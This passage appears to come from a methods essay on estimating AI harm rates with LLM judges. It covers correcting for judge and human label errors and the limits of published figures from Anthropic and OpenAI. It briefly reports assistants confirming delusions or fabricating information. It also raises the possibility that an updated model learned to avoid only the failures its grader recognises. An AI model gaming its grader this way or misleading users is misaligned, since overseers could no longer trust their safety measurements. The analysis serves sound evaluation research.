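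In this example, the judge has to repeat nearly nine-tenths of the people's false flags before it looks better overall than it is. Shared misses make a judge look better than it is more easily. If people miss the same 10% of harmful outputs as the judge and make no other mistakes, the judge's measured sensitivity is 100%. Such overlap is plausible because developers train language models partly on human labels and human writing.

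The corrected rate can differ from the human rate if the share of harmful outputs in the calibration sample differs from the share in the target data. Suppose half of the calibration outputs are truly harmful. Correcting the rate for ordinary traffic with the error rates measured on that sample would give 1.0% if the judge's and the human labelers' errors overlap only by chance, but 2.1% if the judge repeats all of the labelers' false flags. With perfect reference labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give 1% in both cases.

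Recent studies often validate an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, six people working in pairs labeled 90 responses for rule violations. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them 86.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two LLM judges with three people on 80 samples and found kappas of 0.71 for models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final responses. These were also comparable to or higher than the agreement between people.

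These results suggest that the judges could stand in for another human rater on similar material. They can't show that either the people or the judges are right, since shared mistakes also raise agreement. The samples are also far too small to confirm the high specificity needed to estimate a low harm rate.

### Treating people as raters with errors

Dawid-Skene can include people as one more rater and estimate their error rates along with the judges'. Suppose the people in the example and two judges label the same outputs, both judges are as accurate as the one above, and all misses are independent.

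| People's false flags that both judges repeat | Estimate from human labels alone | Dawid-Skene estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap by chance only | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| All | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If people and judges make errors independently, the judges rarely agree with people's false flags, and the model uses that disagreement to recover the true rate. The gain disappears as people and judges make more of the same errors.

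Modeling human labels as fallible can also give a worse estimate than treating them as correct. If the two judges make all the same false flags but overlap with people only by chance, the estimate is about 3%. The model counts the judges' shared false flags as harm that people missed, which implies that people miss about two-thirds of all harm.

The estimated accuracy of a reference can depend heavily on the assumed overlap in errors, as a medical example shows. Keddie and colleagues reanalyzed results of tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 hospital patients in Thailand. One earlier analysis had treated bacterial culture as a perfect reference. When the models allowed for infections that culture missed, culture's estimated sensitivity was 61% if the four blood tests' errors were independent, 74% if those tests shared false positives, and 67% if they shared false negatives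 as well. All three estimates assumed that culture never gives a false positive, which evaluators can't safely assume about human harm labels.

A latent-scale model can give people their own thresholds and noise in the same way, which corrects for severe labels caused by careless reading. But it needs a third rater to identify whose labels are noisier, and noise that people and judges share still biases its estimates.

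Zhang and Martinez treated the labels in VerifyBench as true, so any wrong labels would count as errors by the models. At least two people had labeled each item, and a third had settled disagreements. Still, some labels were hard to adjudicate among the items on which the models disagreed most. Zhang and Martinez suggest adding human errors to their model of repeated judge answers in future work.

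### Mistakes and genuine disagreement

A labeler who misreads an output would probably correct the label on a second look, but one who understands the output and the instructions and uses a different threshold for severity will give the same label again. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each output has one true category, so it treats this consistent disagreement as error and would give careful labelers in the minority low accuracy estimates.

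*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found both mistakes and disagreement in labels on 392 HarmBench conversations. Three human raters disagreed on 30.1% of conversations when judging intent to commit non-violent crime, compared with 8.4% for three leading LLMs. For hate speech, the figures were only 2.3% and 1.4%. With yes-or-no labels, each split among three raters has one dissenter, so about 10% of the individual human labels on non-violent crime differed from the majority.

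Some of those labels were plainly mistakes. An output could belong to several categories, but some raters chose only one. For instance, they labeled a conversation as financial harm but not also as non-violent crime. Mistakes like this would make the estimated rate of non-violent crime too low, and a majority vote wouldn't correct them if most raters misunderstood the task the same way.

Other disagreements follow from who the raters are. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people. Raters' education and experience of toxicity, and how these interacted with the content, helped explain their disagreements. The prompts were chosen to provoke disagreement, so the study doesn't show how common disagreement is in ordinary use. But the results imply that recruiting different people could change a harm rate even if nobody made a mistake.

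Disagreement also varies with the kind of harm. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in South Asian languages, the kappa between GPT-4o and human reviewers was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. Replacing people with LLMs does not settle the ambiguous cases, because LLMs also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of LLMs gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a chatbot safety dataset. The paper infers that people would disagree more, which fits the HarmBench results, but it did not measure human disagreement.

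### When more than one label is defensible

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when raters must choose one label even though they consider several reasonable. They compared this forced choice with a "response set", in which a rater selects every label they consider reasonable.

Their model describes the observed labels for one output as

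O = F·E·θ

Here θ gives the shares of raters who, after careful thought, would accept only "harmful", only "harmless", or both. E contains the probabilities of careless mistakes, and F describes how raters choose a single label when they accept both. Suppose 20% of raters accept only "harmful", 50% accept only "harmless", 30% accept both, and nobody is careless. If the raters who accept both choose "harmful" a third of the time, 30% of the labels will be "harmful". If they choose it two-thirds of the time, 40% will be, although nobody's view of the output has changed.

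Forced choice can also make the wrong judge look best. Suppose that of 1,000 outputs, 20 are clearly harmful and 60 could reasonably receive either label. When people have to choose, they call all 60 harmless. One judge also calls the 60 harmless but misses five of the clearly harmful outputs. A second judge calls all 80 harmful. The first judge looks far better because it disagrees with people five times, compared with 60 for the second, even though people consider every label from the second judge reasonable.

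Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The judges that looked best under forced choice performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The first version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), found a 34% loss on toxicity ratings with five LLMs.

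A later preprint with eight LLMs shows that choosing a model by its agreement with people's forced labels can make a rate estimate worse. On the fluency of news summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed best with those labels by one measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

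The size of these losses depends on the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Guerdan and colleagues asked each LLM for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item, but they had only forced choices from people. They therefore simulated the human response sets at different values of this probability. For several agreement measures, the losses were small when the probability was low. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distributions of human and judge labels, did nearly as well as response sets until the probability reached about 0.2–0.3. Nobody knows what the probability is for real harm raters.

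Evaluators can find out by asking raters for both kinds of label on part of their sample. In the simulations, 100 items with paired labels worked almost as well as response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option, which is simpler.

### Three definitions of the rate

If raters still disagree after correcting their mistakes, evaluators have to decide what the harm rate means. In a hypothetical example, experts score the severity of 1,000 outputs on a scale of 0 to 10.

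| Kind of output | Number | Raters who call it harmful | Experts' severity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 930 | 1% | 0 |
| Crude joke | 30 | 40% | 3 |
| Gory story | 20 | 60% | 4 |
| Wrong drug dose | 10 | 30% | 8 |
| Explicit threat | 10 | 95% | 9 |

The **share of outputs that most raters call harmful** is 30/1,000, or 3.0%, counting the stories and threats. The majority cutoff is a policy choice. If a quarter of raters were enough, the jokes and drug doses would count too, and the rate would be 7.0%.

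**Average share of raters who call an output harmful.** Multiplying the number of outputs in each group by the share of raters who call them harmful, then adding the results, gives 9.3 + 12 + 12 + 3 + 9.5 = 45.8, a rate of 4.6%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen rater would call a randomly chosen output harmful. A fifth of it comes from ordinary answers, which raters label harmful 1% of the time, probably by mistake. This average includes those mistakes, which a majority vote of many raters would remove.

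The harm rate can also be defined as the share of outputs that score at or above a cutoff set by experts. If experts set the cutoff at 7, only the drug doses and threats count as harmful, and the rate is 2.0%. The ten threats are the only outputs that count as harmful under both this definition and the majority definition.

The average share suits questions about how often users would object to what they see, and the majority share suits a rule meant to reflect a community's standards. An expert cut is better for dangers that most people can't recognize, such as the wrong drug dose. But the experts also have to score the outputs, because on a severity scale built from the other raters' labels, the drug dose would sit below the crude joke, and any cut low enough to include the dose would also include the joke.

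Evaluators can choose one of these definitions without noticing, because a correction estimates the harm rate under whatever rule produced the human labels. Here, the correction would give 4.6% if one randomly chosen rater labeled each checked output. With the majority vote of three raters, it would give 3.6%, and it would approach 3.0% only with many more raters per output. The rate would be 1.5% if an output counted as harmful only when all three raters flagged it, and 8.6% if one flag were enough.

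## What can be concluded about rare, severe harms in deployed systems?

Published rates of severe harm in real traffic usually support an upper limit on the true rate better than an estimate of it. Developers can classify millions of conversations, so sampling error is tiny, but they check too few labels to rule out that most "severe" labels are wrong.

### 1,140 severe labels in 1.5 million conversations

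Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied whether conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Because a transcript seldom shows whether the user was misled, the researchers measured the potential for harm. On their scale for "reality distortion potential", a conversation is rated mild if Claude lets a minor factual error pass, and severe if Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information.

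Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious intent, leaving 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, reality distortion potential was mild in about 1 in 60 conversations, moderate in 1 in 245 and severe in 1 in 1,300. The paper reports a severe rate of 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations.

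The paper's method gives a 95% interval of about 0.072% to 0.081% for that rate. The interval accounts only for random error from sampling conversations, so it would be just as narrow if every severe label were wrong.

### What the validation leaves open

To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations in the main sample, so the researchers validated the judge on conversations that users had shared by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They chose 50 in English, deliberately over-representing those that an early version of the judge had rated severe. One person rated each conversation on three scales for disempowerment potential and four for circumstances such as the user's vulnerability.

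This produced 350 human labels. Opus 4.5 matched 74.29% of them exactly and was within one level on 96.29%, so 260 labels matched, 77 were off by one level and 13 were further off. The paper doesn't give a misclassification matrix, so readers can't tell how many of the 90 errors were false severe labels.

Agreement within one level does not measure how often the judge labels moderate conversations severe. A judge that called every moderate conversation severe could still score 100%. This error matters because moderate labels outnumber severe ones by more than five to one. If 0.41% of conversations are truly moderate, mislabeling a tenth of them as severe would account for more than half of the severe labels, and mislabeling 19% would account for all of them.

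The sample is also too small to rule out that all 1,140 severe labels are false. Only 50 of the human labels concern reality distortion. Even if those 50 conversations had been drawn at random from the screened-in conversations that were not severe, and the judge had labeled none of them severe, its false-severe rate on such conversations could still be as high as 5.8%. A rate of 1.03% would be enough to produce all 1,140 severe labels. Ruling out that rate would take about 290 such conversations with no false severe labels.

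The screener reduces false severe labels because the conversations it removes can't receive one. A false-severe rate of 1.03% among screened-in conversations is only 0.076% of all conversations. Given the low raw rate, the whole procedure must have a specificity of at least 99.92%. Even with specificity this high, the data are compatible with no severe cases at all.

The judge does assign some false labels. One of the seven scales measures whether users treat Claude as an authority over them, but the judge also flagged conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to the classifier's limitations. On the same scale, severe labels outnumber moderate ones by more than two to one, perhaps because the judge treats the question as yes-or-no, as LLMs seemed to do with the worst categories of hate speech.

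Some of the harm also appears to be real. In the feedback data, the researchers found a handful of conversations in which they themselves judged that users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions they regretted.

Any severe cases the screener missed would make the published rate too low. To test the screener, Haiku, the researchers ran it and Opus on 5,000 feedback conversations. Haiku removed 11.7% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. If Haiku removed the same share of severe cases from ordinary traffic, correcting for this would raise the rate from 0.076% to 0.086%.

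But this test compared one Claude model with another, so it doesn't reveal cases that both missed. Some of the 11.7% may also have been false flags that Haiku was right to remove. Haiku removed 78.4% of the feedback conversations and 92.65% of ordinary ones, so its miss rate may differ between the two groups.

### A range for the true rate

The correction for checked labels gives the true rate implied by any assumed error rates. In the table, sensitivity is the share of truly severe conversations that pass the screener and receive a severe label. The false-severe rate is the share of non-severe conversations passing the screener that receive a severe label.

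| False-severe rate | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.15% | 0.11% | 0.08% |
| 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.003% |

The true rate could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.15% under these assumptions. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate that 76,000 would involve severe reality distortion potential. The range in the table corresponds to between about 3,000 and 150,000 such conversations.

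The published figure of 0.076% could still be correct. If the false-severe rate were 0.25% and the sensitivity 76%, the false labels and the misses would cancel exactly. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

Their broader claim, that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, is much safer. For reality distortion, it would be false only if the procedure missed more than about a quarter of severe cases, or an even larger share if some of its severe labels were false. The data give no similar assurance that the true rate isn't far below 0.076%.

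The paper also estimates how often distortion was "actualized", meaning that the transcript shows the user adopting a false belief or acting on one. It gives a rate of 0.048% and describes such estimates as likely lower bounds, because many users would never return to report what happened. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the rate is a lower bound only if there are also few false flags. The judge checked for actualized distortion only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe, about 7,200 for reality distortion. Wrongly flagging 10% of those would produce the whole 0.048%.

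The researchers argue that false flags must be rare, because otherwise they would have seen many obvious mistakes by the judge when they searched the feedback data for examples. This is reasonable, but they don't report how many flags they checked.

### Comparisons across topics and over time

A comparison between two groups can be valid even when labeling errors make the estimated rates unreliable, provided the errors are the same in both groups. The errors probably differ across topics. The paper reports moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%) and in under 1% of those about software development.

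The screener alone could create part of this gap. Suppose it passes 60% of relationship conversations and 1% of software ones, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the conversations it receives. The raw rates would be 3% and 0.05%, a sixtyfold difference, even if neither topic contained real harm. To produce the full 8%, the judge would have to wrongly flag about 13% of the relationship conversations it received. The order of the topics is still believable, since people rarely ask for moral verdicts while debugging code, but the size of the ratio is much less certain.

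Similar caution applies to the finding that disempowerment potential is more common among vulnerable users, because Opus 4.5 rated both the potential and the vulnerability. If it misclassified a role-played crisis as real, it could rate both too high, creating an association between them.

The trend over time is less vulnerable to errors by the judge. Sharma and colleagues applied the same judge and prompts to more than 500,000 feedback conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. If a judge's error rates are constant, they can't create a trend, though they can make one look smaller.

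However, the judge's error rates may have changed. New Claude models appeared during the period, and the judge might misclassify their outputs more often because of their style. High-risk topics also became more common, but the measured harm rate rose within those topics too. The shift in topics therefore can't explain the whole increase, though changes within topics still might.

Even a real increase in the feedback data might not mean an increase in ordinary use. As models improve, users may send fewer complaints about basic failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. Human labels for a random sample from each end of the period would show whether the judge's behavior had changed, but not whether the people giving feedback had. Privacy is less of an obstacle to this labeling because users chose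 to share these conversations.

Conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. If the judge's false flags were a random sample of other conversations, they would shrink this difference, so the true difference would be larger than the measured one. But the judge may be more likely to mistakenly flag warm, supportive conversations, which users may like anyway.

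### A study that corrected its rates

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) measured how often 17 language models expressed authoritarian views. Their benchmark doesn't use real traffic, but it is a practical example of correcting a rate for a judge's errors. They applied the Rogan-Gladen correction and computed intervals by repeatedly resampling both the models' responses and the human-labeled responses, recalculating the judge's error rates each time.

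In one test, models discussed statements from psychology questionnaires, and a response counted as authoritarian only if three LLM judges agreed. On 200 human-labeled responses, reweighted to match the full set, this panel had a sensitivity of 38% and a false-flag rate of 3%. For the Russian model GigaChat, the corrected rate was 79%, which implies a raw rate of about 31%. The 95% interval was wide, from 52% to 100%, because J (sensitivity minus false-flag rate) is only 0.35. If the panel's true sensitivity were 31% instead of 38%, the corrected rate would be 99%.

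In a more realistic test, models wrote answers to 1,000 prompts on political issues. A single judge trained for the task had a sensitivity of 58% and a false-flag rate that rounds to 0.00. The highest corrected rate was 7.7%, with an interval from 4.8% to 14.1%, and one model had a rate of 0.5%.

The rounding matters for the low rates, because "0.00" could mean anything up to 0.5%. The highest rate is more reliable. A model with a corrected rate of 0.5% would have a raw rate of no more than about 0.8%, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.8% of its responses. If the judge wrongly flagged no larger a share of the other models' responses, the highest rate would still be about 7%.

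That condition is uncertain because Einwiller and colleagues used one set of error rates for all 17 models, the practice that failed in Fiedler's test. After training the judge, they had only about 60 human-labeled responses left. If they split the data proportionally, about 16 of those were responses that an earlier judge had passed, the group that represents most ordinary answers. Resampling can't add false flags that a sample doesn't contain, so the intervals for this test may be too narrow.

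### Developers' other estimates

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are harder to correct. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure distress or attachment among users, not harmful responses.

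OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. But it doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity of its detection method, or an uncertainty interval for the estimates. A false-flag rate of one message in 2,000 would produce the entire 0.05% even if none of the flagged messages were real cases. The clinicians' 71–77% agreement doesn't show how accurate the estimates are, because the clinicians were rating ChatGPT's responses, not signs of distress in users' messages.

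In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that an update reduced undesirable responses in mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. Interpreting this comparison requires less information about the grader's errors. If the grader's error rates stayed the same and J was positive, the true reduction was at least 65%, because false flags don't fall when harm does. But OpenAI used the same written taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so the updated model may have learned to avoid the failures that the grader recognizes while still producing others.

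System cards often report results on deliberately difficult conversations, as OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 card and its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra both do. Correcting the grader's mistakes would give a more accurate failure rate on those conversations, but it wouldn't give the harm rate in ordinary use.

### What a report needs to publish

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a language model to look for signs of mental ill health in 2,977 British police incident logs. Correcting the results with a small table of counts cut the "uncertain" category from 17.3% to 5.7% and raised "strong evidence" from 12.1% to 17.1%.

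Relins and Birks published the results of checking 250 passages, so a reader can nearly reproduce their correction by hand. Of 62 "uncertain" labels, the reviewers kept 9, raised 16 to "strong" and rejected or lowered 37. They also raised 5 of 131 "no evidence" labels and kept all 57 "strong" ones. Applying these proportions to the raw rates gives 5.2% uncertain and 16.6% strong. The published figures differ slightly, partly because Relins and Birks corrected passages before combining them into incidents.

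For a harm rate, a reader would need:

- the definition of each severity level, the unit counted, the dates covered and any excluded conversations
- the number of outputs at each stage, including how many the screener removed and how many received each label
- a table of judge labels against human labels for each scale, in counts, with enough detail to separate the results by model and topic
- where the checked outputs came from and the probability of choosing each one, including those the screener removed
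- who supplied the human labels, how often they disagreed and how they settled disagreements
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and whether anyone adjusted the prompt using the same checked outputs.

The studies above meet different parts of this list.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Einwiller and colleagues | Relins and Birks | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's instructions | Published | Published | Published | Not given |
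| Human check of the labels | 50 conversations, seven scales | 200 and 296 responses | 250 passages | Not given |
| Judge's errors | Agreement rates only | Sensitivity and false-flag rate, rounded | Counts for each label | Not given |
| Interval allows for judge error | No | Yes | Yes | No interval |

A developer that can't release conversations for privacy reasons can still release counts. For reality distortion, the matrix missing from Sharma and colleagues' paper would be a table of 16 counts that add up to 50. The sample would be too small to determine the severe rate, but the table would show whether the judge tended to rate moderate conversations as severe.
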